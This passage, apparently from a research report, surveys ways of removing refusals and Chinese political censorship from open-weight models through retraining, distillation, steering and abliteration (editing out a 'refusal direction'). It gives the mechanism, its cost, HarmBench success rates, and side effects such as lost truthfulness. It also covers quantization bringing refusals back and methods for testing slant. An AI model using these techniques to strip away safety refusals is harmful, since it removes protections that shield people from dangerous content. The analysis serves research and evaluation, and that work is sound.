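The Dolphin approach is meant to stop the model from refusing, so it doesn't require deciding what is true about a contested subject. That makes it simpler than the political retraining of R1, but also less selective. Perplexity and Microsoft trained their models on answers to questions about particular subjects. A modifier who trains a model not to refuse in general has no obvious way to keep the refusals that nearly everyone would want, except by using some of the examples to train them back in, as Microsoft did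 with its 110,000 examples.

### Retrained models in 2026

Companies continued to release altered Chinese models in 2026, and some published more careful measurements. Multiverse Computing followed R1 Slim in September with Quasar 1.1, a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The company announced in *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* that the political restrictions "are gone", but by its own figures Quasar 1.1 still refused 41% of politically sensitive prompts, compared with 71.2% for GLM-5.2.

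The same announcement casts some doubt on the account of R1 Slim. Multiverse now writes that compression changes none of GLM-5.2's political restrictions. The previous Quasar, which had been compressed, still refused 63.8% of the sensitive prompts. For the new version, the company used steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, instead of training the refusals away. R1 may have stored its restrictions in a way that made them easier to remove, but the simpler explanation is that compression played little part in removing them from either model. Quasar 1.1 kept its safety refusals, declining 93% of the harmful prompts in a standard benchmark.

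The Japanese company Sakana AI retrained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on its own data to make Namazu, a model meant mainly to suit Japanese business and offered through Sakana's service. Sakana also tuned it to refuse less on certain topics and to reduce bias. The score rose from 34.1% to 56.3% on Sakana's own test of whether answers avoid leaning towards any one country's values. This is one of the few corporate tests of slant, and the modest result suggests that slant is harder to train away than refusal. Sakana has not yet published the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how it decided what a neutral answer is.

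In October 2026, two companies published altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found no independent replication of either company's results by 1 November. Interpretic AI changed Qwen3.8-27B with what it calls a targeted weight edit and tested it on Pan and Xu's 145 questions. According to the article's Chinese edition, 113 of these questions were politically sensitive, and an AI judge marked 98 of the original model's answers to them as censored, compared with 4 of the altered model's. Interpretic does not name the judge or mention any human check. It warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

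The other company, Hirundo, retrained Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, and looked for political bias in the security of the code. Hirundo asked the original model to write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then tested the finished programs with automated attacks. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

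Hirundo used what it calls behavioural unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model and keep its other abilities. The share of answers that were censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on Hirundo's own set of 500 questions. The main gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant, though one remained between the American contractor and the neutral client on another measure. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model produced about as many working programs as before, and about as many insecure ones.

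The security finding is intriguing, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, and says it can't tell whether anyone introduced the bias deliberately. The finding is still a reminder that political training can affect nonpolitical answers, and a modifier who tests only questions about Tiananmen would miss this effect.

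Developers can also avoid a model's restrictions by training a different model on its output. CTGT, the San Francisco company that tested DeepSeek's V4 Flash, did this for research. Albergotti reports that the new model did not inherit V4 Flash's censorship. When asked about the detention of Uyghurs, it answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held them in "internment-type facilities". DeepSeek's own distilled models also hardly censored anything. A likely reason is that training examples chosen to teach other skills contain few political refusals for the new model to copy. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish the cause or check what happened to the safety restrictions.

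Microsoft has also built its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states that the company does not distil from other labs' models, so MAI-Thinking-1 has no inherited restrictions to remove.

The table sets out what changed in the four main cases.

| Model | Removed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Nearly all refusals on the political topics that Microsoft tested | R1's weak safety restrictions and most of its reasoning, with a loss in Chinese mathematics | Political answers from undisclosed sources |
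| MAI-DS-R1 | Nearly all refusals on the same topics | R1's reasoning, and possibly some of its slant | More safety refusals, above all for copyrighted text |
| DeepSeek R1 Slim | Over 300 billion weights and, by Multiverse's account, the political restrictions | By Multiverse's account, most of R1's accuracy and its safety protections | Retraining on undisclosed data to repair the compressed model |
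| Dolphin, Venice edition | Nearly all refusals, by Venice's account | Mistral's underlying knowledge, to an unmeasured extent | No replacement safety restrictions that 10a Labs mentions |

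## Removing refusals by editing the weights, and what else changes

Unlike retraining, abliteration doesn't require the modifier to write or find example answers. A language model processes each token by passing a long list of numbers, its internal state, through a series of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. In many models, requests that lead to a refusal shift the numbers in a consistent pattern, called the refusal direction. Abliteration changes the weights so that the layers can no longer produce that pattern. In the best edited models, general knowledge and reasoning stay roughly the same, but truthfulness and judgement seem to change. The technique therefore seems less precise than its promoters claim when they call it surgical, meaning that it removes refusals and changes nothing else.

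### One pattern in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the technique in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the internal states that harmful instructions produced, did the same for harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other to get a list of numbers that describes how the two groups differ.

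Such a difference could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested the effects of suppressing the pattern and of adding it. When they suppressed it, refusals of 100 harmful instructions fell sharply, and a separate safety classifier marked many of the new answers as unsafe. Llama 3 70B, for example, had declined to write a defamatory article claiming that an American president was addicted to heroin, but now it wrote one. When they added the pattern to the processing of 100 harmless instructions, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B would no longer list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the pattern helps to cause refusal.

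Editing the weights so that no layer can produce the pattern is mathematically equivalent to suppressing it while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the edit costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

Their results also show that the edit removes a model's trained refusals but not restrictions set by a system prompt. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, the edited Qwen models produced the requested content 78% to 84% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models did so 61% to 80% of the time without Meta's default system prompt, but only 4% to 23% of the time with it. This is probably because the edited models could still follow instructions, including the prompt's instruction to avoid harmful content.

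The researchers call their study an existence proof and warn that their findings may not hold for larger or later models. They also found that one jailbreak, a string of near-nonsense text that gets Qwen 1.8B to answer harmful requests, suppresses the refusal direction. This jailbreak and the weight edit therefore seem to work through the same mechanism, but the researchers examined only one such string on one model.

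### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal is less simple than the paper's title implies. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had a computer search for directions that meet two requirements. Adding more of the direction must make refusal more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The search found whole families of directions that work. Each family is a cone, built from several directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ at right angles to each other, and any mixture

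λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

also controls refusal, provided that none of the amounts λ is negative and at least one is above zero.

Directions at right angles can still affect one another, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed. They found several, which suggests that a model has more than one mechanism for refusing.

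Models also decline requests for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, typically at an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees to the others. Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced, such as moral objections or reminders that the model is not human.

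Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests associated with other kinds of refusal. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, more than removing any direction computed from a single kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core but also have components of their own. None of the 11 kinds was political censorship. If R1's stock replies about Taiwan depend partly on a separate direction, an edit aimed at safety refusals could leave many of them in place.

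A failed edit doesn't prove that a model's refusals are hard to remove. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited older and newer models from several families and tested them on 972 harmful requests. The simplest one-direction edit left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90% of them, about as many as before. Another kind of edit, which does not estimate a refusal direction, left the same model refusing 0.6%. The two edits differ in too many other ways to show that Gemma 4 spreads refusal over many directions. Newer models were not generally more resistant either, since one-direction edits worked about as well on Mistral Small 3.2 as on its predecessor.

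### Why the edit affects other traits

Simple geometry explains why side effects are likely. Suppose that a model's internal state has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model tends towards refusal, and the second measures some other trait, such as caution about doubtful claims. A request produces the state *x* = (3, 4). To remove a direction *r* of length 1, the edit finds how much of *x* lies along *r* and subtracts it:

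*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

Here *x* · *r* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If *x* is (3, 4) and the refusal direction *r* is (1, 0), then *x* · *r* is 3, and the edit leaves (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4), which removes the tendency to refuse without changing the other trait.

But suppose the direction is tilted to (0.8, 0.6). Then *x* · *r* is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The edit subtracts 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88) and leaves (−0.84, 1.12). The other trait has shrunk from 4 to 1.12, or by 72%.

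The same edit affects requests the model would never have refused. A harmless request might produce the state (0, 4), with no tendency to refuse. Removing the tilted direction changes this to (−1.92, 2.56), so the other trait still loses 36%.

An estimated refusal direction can partly capture other traits because the modifier estimated it badly. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and tone, so the difference between the model's average internal activity on each set partly reflects those differences. Better estimation can correct this error. The model may also use some of the same internal activity for refusal and for another trait, in which case removing even a perfectly estimated direction has side effects.

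In real models, an internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. An edit that targets refusal precisely should therefore do little harm to most abilities and more harm to traits that resemble refusal.

### Knowledge, mathematics and programming

Arditi and colleagues reported that their edit had minimal effect on other capabilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Across all the models, most changes were small enough that chance could explain them. This is good evidence that a model can keep its abilities after the edit, but it covers only one careful version of the edit on models from 2024 or earlier.

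Other versions can do much more damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four public tools on 16 models. Only three of the models had scores from before the edit, and three tools had results on them, which gives nine comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the largest gain and the largest loss both came from Yi-1.5-9B. It solved 70.89% of the problems before editing, 72.40% after one tool's edit (a gain of 1.51 percentage points) and 52.08% after another's (a loss of 18.81). The gain is small enough to be chance, but the loss is too large for that. Of the other seven comparisons, one showed a loss of about 4.5 points and the rest showed losses of less than one point.

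Young suggested that mathematics and refusal may share internal mechanisms because the loss in mathematical performance was so large. But two other tools edited the same model and barely changed its mathematical performance, so poor execution is the more likely cause. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the study gives refusal rates only for the tool that caused the large loss, and the others may have preserved mathematical performance partly by removing fewer refusals.

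The effects of an edit depend on its strength. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one model edited to many different strengths. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and wants them to answer soldiers' questions about weapons and terrorism. Before editing, the company's model, based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, answered only 3% of 221 such questions written by US Army veterans. Each row of the table is a differently edited version, and the last four columns give the relative change in score from the unedited model.

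| Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks | General tests | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% | −10.7% | +1.0% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% | +0.3% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% | +0.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% | +0.8% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% | −1.7% |

Removing the first two-thirds of the refusals reduced performance only slightly on average, but removing most of the rest reduced it much more. The last row shows the strongest edit, which also reduced the share of questions answered, probably because it had damaged the model. Scores in school mathematics hardly changed, so the editing does not damage this skill in every model. The researchers found that the reasoning behind the new errors was as long as before but more often wrong. Their company builds military models, so it stands to benefit from their conclusion that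 abliteration is a stopgap and that armed forces need models trained without refusals from the start.

A publicly available edit of Google's Gemma 3 12B did worse. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, but its average score on the general tests fell by 12.3% and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, by 27.8%. Yet by the usual measure of damage, the KL divergence, the model had hardly changed, with a result of 0.10. The KL divergence is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all possible next tokens, where *P* is the probability the original model gives a token and *Q* is the probability the edited model gives it. It is zero if the two models agree, and about 0.04 if the original gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the edited model gives them 80% and 20%.

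Abliteration tools usually calculate this divergence only for the first token of a reply, so it cannot reflect a mistake in the middle of a long calculation. In the 2026 study, Young found no correlation between first-token divergence and lost ability. A similar measure that covered whole answers did correlate with the losses, but only moderately.

That study also gives the best recent evidence on the losses. Across 42 edited models, including versions of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, the average change on five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Some scores on individual tests fell further, and one edit lowered OLMo 2 32B's score on a programming test by 13.2 points. In a separate experiment, a variant meant to remove the refusal direction more completely lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on another programming test by 53 points, even though the first-token measure stayed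 within Young's limit.

Large losses of this kind are often avoidable. Among the edited models that others had already published, Young found a version of Qwen3.8-27B that refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for the original. Its average score was within one point of the original's. A version of OLMo 3.1 32B that refused 0.7% also scored within one point of its original on average. At least some current models can therefore lose nearly all their refusals and keep almost all the abilities that these tests measure. Nobody has shown that this is possible for every model, and EdgeRunner's results suggest that it may be harder for gpt-oss-20b.

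### Truthfulness, and some improvements

Losses on TruthfulQA are more persistent. This benchmark tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions in subjects such as health, law and politics. In the original study, scores consistently fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points for the largest model in each family. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a drop of 7.1 points after abliteration, while scores on three other tests changed by at most one point.

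Part of this loss comes from a poor choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues replaced the usual direction, a difference between averages, with one optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged. This reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by about 40% on average across seven models. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the optimised direction, compared with 52.8% with the usual one.

The rest of the loss may reflect an overlap between refusal and truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse. A model may use some of the same internal activity to decline to write a conspiracy theory and to reject one as false. This remains a hypothesis, because an even better edit might reduce the loss further, but none of these studies removed most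 refusals without some loss on this test. The loss is a concern for anyone who edits a model to get more truthful answers about politics, although TruthfulQA does not test knowledge of Chinese history.

Some side effects are improvements. In the 2026 study, 41 of the 42 models refused fewer harmless requests than their originals did. In the study of criminal courts, the unedited model sometimes left crucial details of an offence out of its summaries. Abliteration cut the share of summaries flagged as sanitised from 12.3% to 3.7%, but it also raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 14.5% to 55.5%.

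*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction made five models better at detecting changes to their own internal activity. The researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into each model while it ran and tested whether the model could report that something had been inserted. The largest gain for each model ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points, after allowing for false alarms. Removing a random direction of the same size generally brought no improvement, so the effect seems specific to refusal. One possible explanation is that models learn to deny having inner states and that this denial uses some of the same machinery as refusal. That would fit the finding by Joad and colleagues that requests which treat a model as human produce a distinct kind of refusal.

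### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Tests of ability cannot show whether an edit changes a model's inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looks for such changes in a task that involves no refusals. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models discuss shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. The experiment reused the fund's analyst briefs and debates on 60 companies over 18 weeks and changed only the model that made the final decision. That model predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against its decision.

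The four models were Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated copy of each made by huihui-ai. Each model made five decisions per company per week, for a total of 60 × 18 × 5 × 4 = 21,600. The two original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models given the same evidence probably reflects inclination rather than skill.

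| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions for one week, not two or four | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals, but this did not make them better investors. The market's rise over most of the period can't explain the gap in optimism, because each pair of models had identical evidence. The gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen in weeks when the market fell. General damage from the edit is also an unlikely explanation, because Qwen followed the instructions as well as before and Gemma was only slightly less specific about what would change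 its prediction.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. Fafuła emphasises that the same edit moved confidence in opposite directions, which counts against the idea that abliteration simply makes models speak more freely. But Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. Almost no predictions fell below the threshold set in advance, which made it useless. The list of doubt words was also made after the experiment. Of the three effects Fafuła predicted, only the optimism was clearly confirmed as planned.

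The study covers only one task and one language, Polish. It also covers only one modifier, huihui-ai, which has not fully published its procedure, so poor execution could account for some or all of the shift. Unlike the introspection researchers, Fafuła did not test a random edit of similar size, so the optimism may come from disturbing the weights in any way rather than from removing refusal. Either way, a person who used one of these edited models as an adviser would get different advice on questions unrelated to refusal.

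Some differences between an edited copy and its original don't come from the edit to the weights. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the form the model expects, and this garbled the instructions in the first run. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with Google's template. An earlier pilot had compared two models that were quantized differently, and its main finding, that abliteration removes doubt, did not fully hold up in the cleaner experiment. Anyone who downloads an altered model also gets the modifier's template and quantization, and a comparison with the original can easily mistake their effects for those of the edit.

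## What remains of the maker's restrictions afterwards

A modified model that no longer refuses questions may still repeat its maker's political line or lack the facts to answer properly. Counting refusals doesn't measure slant or knowledge, so each needs a separate test. Modifiers can remove nearly all of a model's political refusals, although quantization can bring them back. Tested models usually contained the main facts about famous events before modification. Slant is more persistent than refusal, and removing refusals sometimes exposes more of it.

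### A search for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program that searches for the topics a model refuses, rather than relying on a fixed set of test questions. The program supplies the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of subjects it avoids. The model may have made up some of that list, so the program tests each subject separately. It has the model write six requests about the subject, then gives them back to it. If at least half fail, the program counts the subject as refused and uses it to prompt further lists.

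The researchers first tried the search on Tulu-3-8B, an American model whose published training data show which 36 topics it learned to refuse. According to the paper's abstract, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the detailed results add up to 30. Four of the six misses in those results were requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share a dream. Asking Tulu-3 what it refuses worked almost as well, finding 28 topics with fewer prompts.

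The search was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on R1's output. It found Chinese political restrictions that direct questions about what the model refuses did not reveal. These restrictions covered Taiwan, human rights, the Covid-19 pandemic and every other group of political topics in the comparison. Llama-3.3-70B refused none of these topics, so the political refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training. Both models refused requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm.

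This result seems to conflict with the finding by Naseh and colleagues that DeepSeek's distilled models hardly censored anything. The set-up may explain the difference. In the new study, 96% of DeepSeek-R1-70B's refusals contained no written reasoning. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, note that DeepSeek recommends starting each reply in a way that forces the model to reason. If Naseh and colleagues followed that advice, they may have prevented the refusals they were testing for.

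The third model in the comparison was R1-1776-70B, Perplexity's decensored version of DeepSeek-R1-70B. Its 8-bit version refused ten groups of Chinese political topics that the full-precision version, with 16 bits per weight, did not refuse. When Rager and colleagues asked about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, the full-precision model reasoned about the question and described the pro-democracy protests. The 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and gave R1's stock refusal. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

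Perplexity's own service had the same problem. One of the company's engineers confirmed that the service ran a quantized version of the model, while the company had evaluated the full-precision version for censorship during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after it released R1 1776.

The study measures only refusals, so it does not show whether the full-precision model's answers were slanted. The search can also miss topics, as it did with Tulu-3, and its results can't show whether a maker trained a refusal deliberately.

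### Why a small numerical change could matter

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser scale. Suppose a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, and 8-bit storage allows 255 evenly spaced values in this range, about 0.0079 apart. If retraining moves one weight from 0.0200 to 0.0210, both values round to 0.0236, so the stored weight is the same as it would have been without retraining.

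Rounding erases the retraining's change to some weights and enlarges it in others. For example, a weight that went from 0.0190 to 0.0200 crosses a rounding boundary, so its stored value goes from 0.0157 to 0.0236, a change about eight times as large as the original. Across many weights the two effects roughly balance, so rounding should make the retraining less exact without undoing it.

Blurring could still bring refusals back if the model's behaviour depends on a close decision at the start of the reply. A model of this kind either begins to reason or skips straight to an answer. If these are the only two likely continuations, the probability that it reasons is

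1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the gap between the scores that the model gives to the two options. At a gap of 2 in favour of reasoning, the model reasons 88% of the time. At a gap of 2 in the other direction, it does so only 12% of the time. A moderate shift in one score could therefore turn a full answer into a stock refusal.

Rager and colleagues did not test the cause, so all of this is conjecture. Random rounding errors should push some topics towards refusal and others away from it, so they do not easily explain why ten groups of topics changed in the same direction. Perhaps the retraining relied on many small, coordinated changes that rounding errors disrupt more easily than the older pattern. The 8-bit copy may also have differed in its software or settings.

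The study's method of counting refusals may also exaggerate the jump. It counts a topic as refused only when at least three of six requests fail, so the full-precision model may have kept some tendency to refuse that the search did not record. The 8-bit model also kept some of Perplexity's changes, since it still answered questions about protests, which DeepSeek's version refused.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

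If a model gives correct information about a restricted subject without any new training on that subject, the information must already be in its weights. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to test R1-0528, the updated R1. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. To mark the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the replies of GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, and had a Google model check them.

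The researchers asked R1-0528 each question ten times and counted a fact as known if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. Under normal conditions, 26% of the facts met this standard. The researchers then put 16 unrelated questions before each test question, along with correct answers that R1-0528 had written. This raised the share to 92%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 98%. The unrelated examples could not have supplied facts about Tibet or Falun Gong, so R1-0528 evidently held most of them already.

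Two other Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, also stated many more facts after the same treatment, although Qwen3.5 reached only 67%. Prompting it differently raised this to 81%, so a low score may mean that the method failed to bring out facts stored in the model.

Censored models can also recognise many of their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B its own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones as inaccurate. GPT-4.1-mini, which has had no Chinese political training, did only slightly better, at 90% and 6%.

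This evidence is consistent with the audit by Qiu and colleagues, in which R1's written reasoning mentioned topics that its final answers left out. It is stronger than the audit because it comes from checking specific facts. Naseh and colleagues report a jailbreak that got past R1's restrictions on about 98% of their questions, but the resulting replies were not necessarily correct.

The main limit of the study by Casademunt and colleagues is that they asked for questions about well-known aspects of each subject, which uncensored text from outside China covers well. The results are much weaker evidence about subjects such as a local protest, if censors removed posts about it from the Chinese internet within hours. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) argues that training on text that has survived state censorship can itself bias a model against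 prohibited views. Removing refusals would not obviously correct that bias.

### Slant after the refusals are gone

An informal test from June 2024 was an early sign that refusals can hide slanted answers. For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin (2024) collected about 95 questions that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused in English. The model refused far fewer of them in Chinese, but many of its replies were lectures or nationalist propaganda. When asked in Chinese about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022, it told the story of a woman who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s.

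Leonard Lin then abliterated the model, which reduced its refusals in English from nearly 100% to about 20%. The new English answers tended to take the same positions as its answers in Chinese. The model had always refused to discuss the Uyghur detention camps in English, but after the edit it called them "a complete lie" and praised the Chinese government's protection of human rights. A reader who knows little about Xinjiang is probably worse off with this false answer than with no answer, even though it would count as an improvement if only refusals were measured.

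This was a weekend project, and Leonard Lin did not count the slanted answers. Cyberey and Evans were more systematic, giving 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, including some from Leonard Lin's collection, to three distilled DeepSeek models based on Qwen2.5. The models refused between 25% and 44% of the prompts. In many other cases they skipped their reasoning and answered without any refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans put the share of such answers at more than 44%, but their detailed figures range from 33% to 44%, depending on the model.

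Many of these answers seemed to follow the Chinese government's position, though the paper gives examples but no count. Skipped reasoning is also an imperfect sign of slant, because Rager and colleagues found it in short, harmless answers as well as in long ones that followed the official line.

Cyberey and Evans also adjusted one model's internal activity to make it reason about such questions. On Taiwan's independence, the unadjusted model's answer defended the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. With a moderate adjustment, the answer described the issue as complex, and with a stronger one, it described Taiwan as an independent nation. The adjustment changed the position the model gave as well as how readily it discussed the subject, and none of the three answers is obviously the uncensored one.

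Casademunt and colleagues tested more directly how abliteration affects accuracy. They compared two Qwen3 models with abliterated copies from huihui-ai, which had also been lightly retrained to repair any damage. The table shows results for the same 90 questions, with ten replies to each.

| | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, abliterated | Qwen3-VL-8B, original | Qwen3-VL-8B, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
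| Replies that refused | 6.4% | 0.8% | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Replies that contradicted at least one known fact | 36.6% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 57.8% |
| Known facts that an average reply mentioned | 44.9% | 61.2% | 14.1% | 24.5% |

Refusals almost disappeared from both models. Qwen3-32B also became more accurate, although nearly a quarter of its replies still contradicted a known fact. Qwen3-VL-8B gave more true information but also more false information. A likely reason is that the edit replaced refusals with fuller answers, which have more room for both. Some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than official narratives, but GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a known fact in only 3.9% of its replies.

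The choice of questions affects these results. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3-32B often answered inaccurately, and they expect abliteration to remove most of the censorship when a model always refuses a question. Leonard Lin's experience with Qwen 2 suggests otherwise. That model had refused nearly all the test questions, but it still produced propaganda once the refusals were gone.

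Training the models to be honest in general, with no examples about China, also had mixed results. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B's average reply included 52% of the known facts, up from 14%, but 37% of its replies still contained a false claim. None of the techniques in the study eliminated false answers.

An edit can also replace censorship with false answers. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) suppressed the internal pattern that marks a question as sensitive in Chinese politics in four models. This pattern is different from the refusal direction. Qwen3-8B then stopped refusing but confused basic history, for example substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and the Battle of Waterloo for Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event and about 1% were accurate.

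Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores political sensitivity and historical knowledge in overlapping ways. The strength of the edit may also have caused the wrong events. A standard edit subtracts a pattern once, but Frank subtracted it 2 to 20 times, which reverses the pattern and can damage the model. Suppressing the safety refusal pattern instead produced no wrong events, so the choice of pattern also mattered.

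According to Frank, the edit removed the censorship from the other three models and left accurate answers, but the counts support this only weakly. Of 32 replies, 15 were accurate before the edit and 17 afterwards, while the number that evaded the question in line with Communist Party positions fell from 6 to 4. One of the three models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, had no Chinese political training to remove.

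### What a sound test would include

A model that refuses nothing can still give extremely slanted answers. Frank gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese and counted no refusals, yet an AI judge gave its answers an average score of 5 out of 5 for following the official narrative. Nobody had decensored this model, but a company could have passed it off as decensored by using a test that counted only refusals.

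As the case of R1 1776 shows, the evidence needs to come from the copy people will use, with the same quantization, template and system prompt. The tester also needs results for the original model on the same questions, with the same settings.

Some of the questions should come from outside the modifier's list. The search by Rager and colleagues is one way to find them, and asking the model what it refuses is not a reliable substitute. Each political question also needs a closely matched question without the sensitive element, as in the matched requests of Liu and colleagues, to separate censorship from general caution. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses a related method, masking the political content of a prompt and checking whether the model then refuses less often.

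A handful of questions is not enough to show that a model has stopped refusing. If a model refuses a share *p* of all such questions, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that refuses 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering ten questions in a row. To rule out a refusal rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 questions with no refusals. In a screening of 46 models, Frank first used eight prompts about China and eight parallel ones about other countries. Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor the prompts about China 88 percentage points more often than the others. With 32 prompts of each kind, the gap fell to 9 points.

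Testing in only one language can make a model seem more or less restricted than it is. GLM-Z1-9B, a Chinese model, answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused some and slanted many of the others. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models more often deflected requests in Chinese instead of refusing them outright, so a count of refusals in English would not carry over to Chinese. In a test described in Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, however, Qwen discussed China's management of public opinion more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English. The list of restricted subjects can also change with the language. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) notes that R1-0528 produced a completely different list in Chinese.

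Refusals, false claims, missing facts and official framing need separate scores. Unlike most company tests, Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder covered propaganda as well as censorship, but it combined them in one figure, so a fall in that figure could come mostly from fewer refusals. To score knowledge, the tester needs a list of facts that a good answer should contain, including some about obscure events as well as famous ones.

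Human judgement is especially important when testing for slant. Two people who independently marked 128 answers for Frank agreed perfectly on which were refusals, scoring 1 where 0 means no better than chance. Their agreement was 0.79 on propaganda and only 0.40 on evasion. AI judges found two to three times as much political evasion as people did, whereas those used by Yang and colleagues missed much of the official framing, so a tester can't assume which way an AI judge will err.

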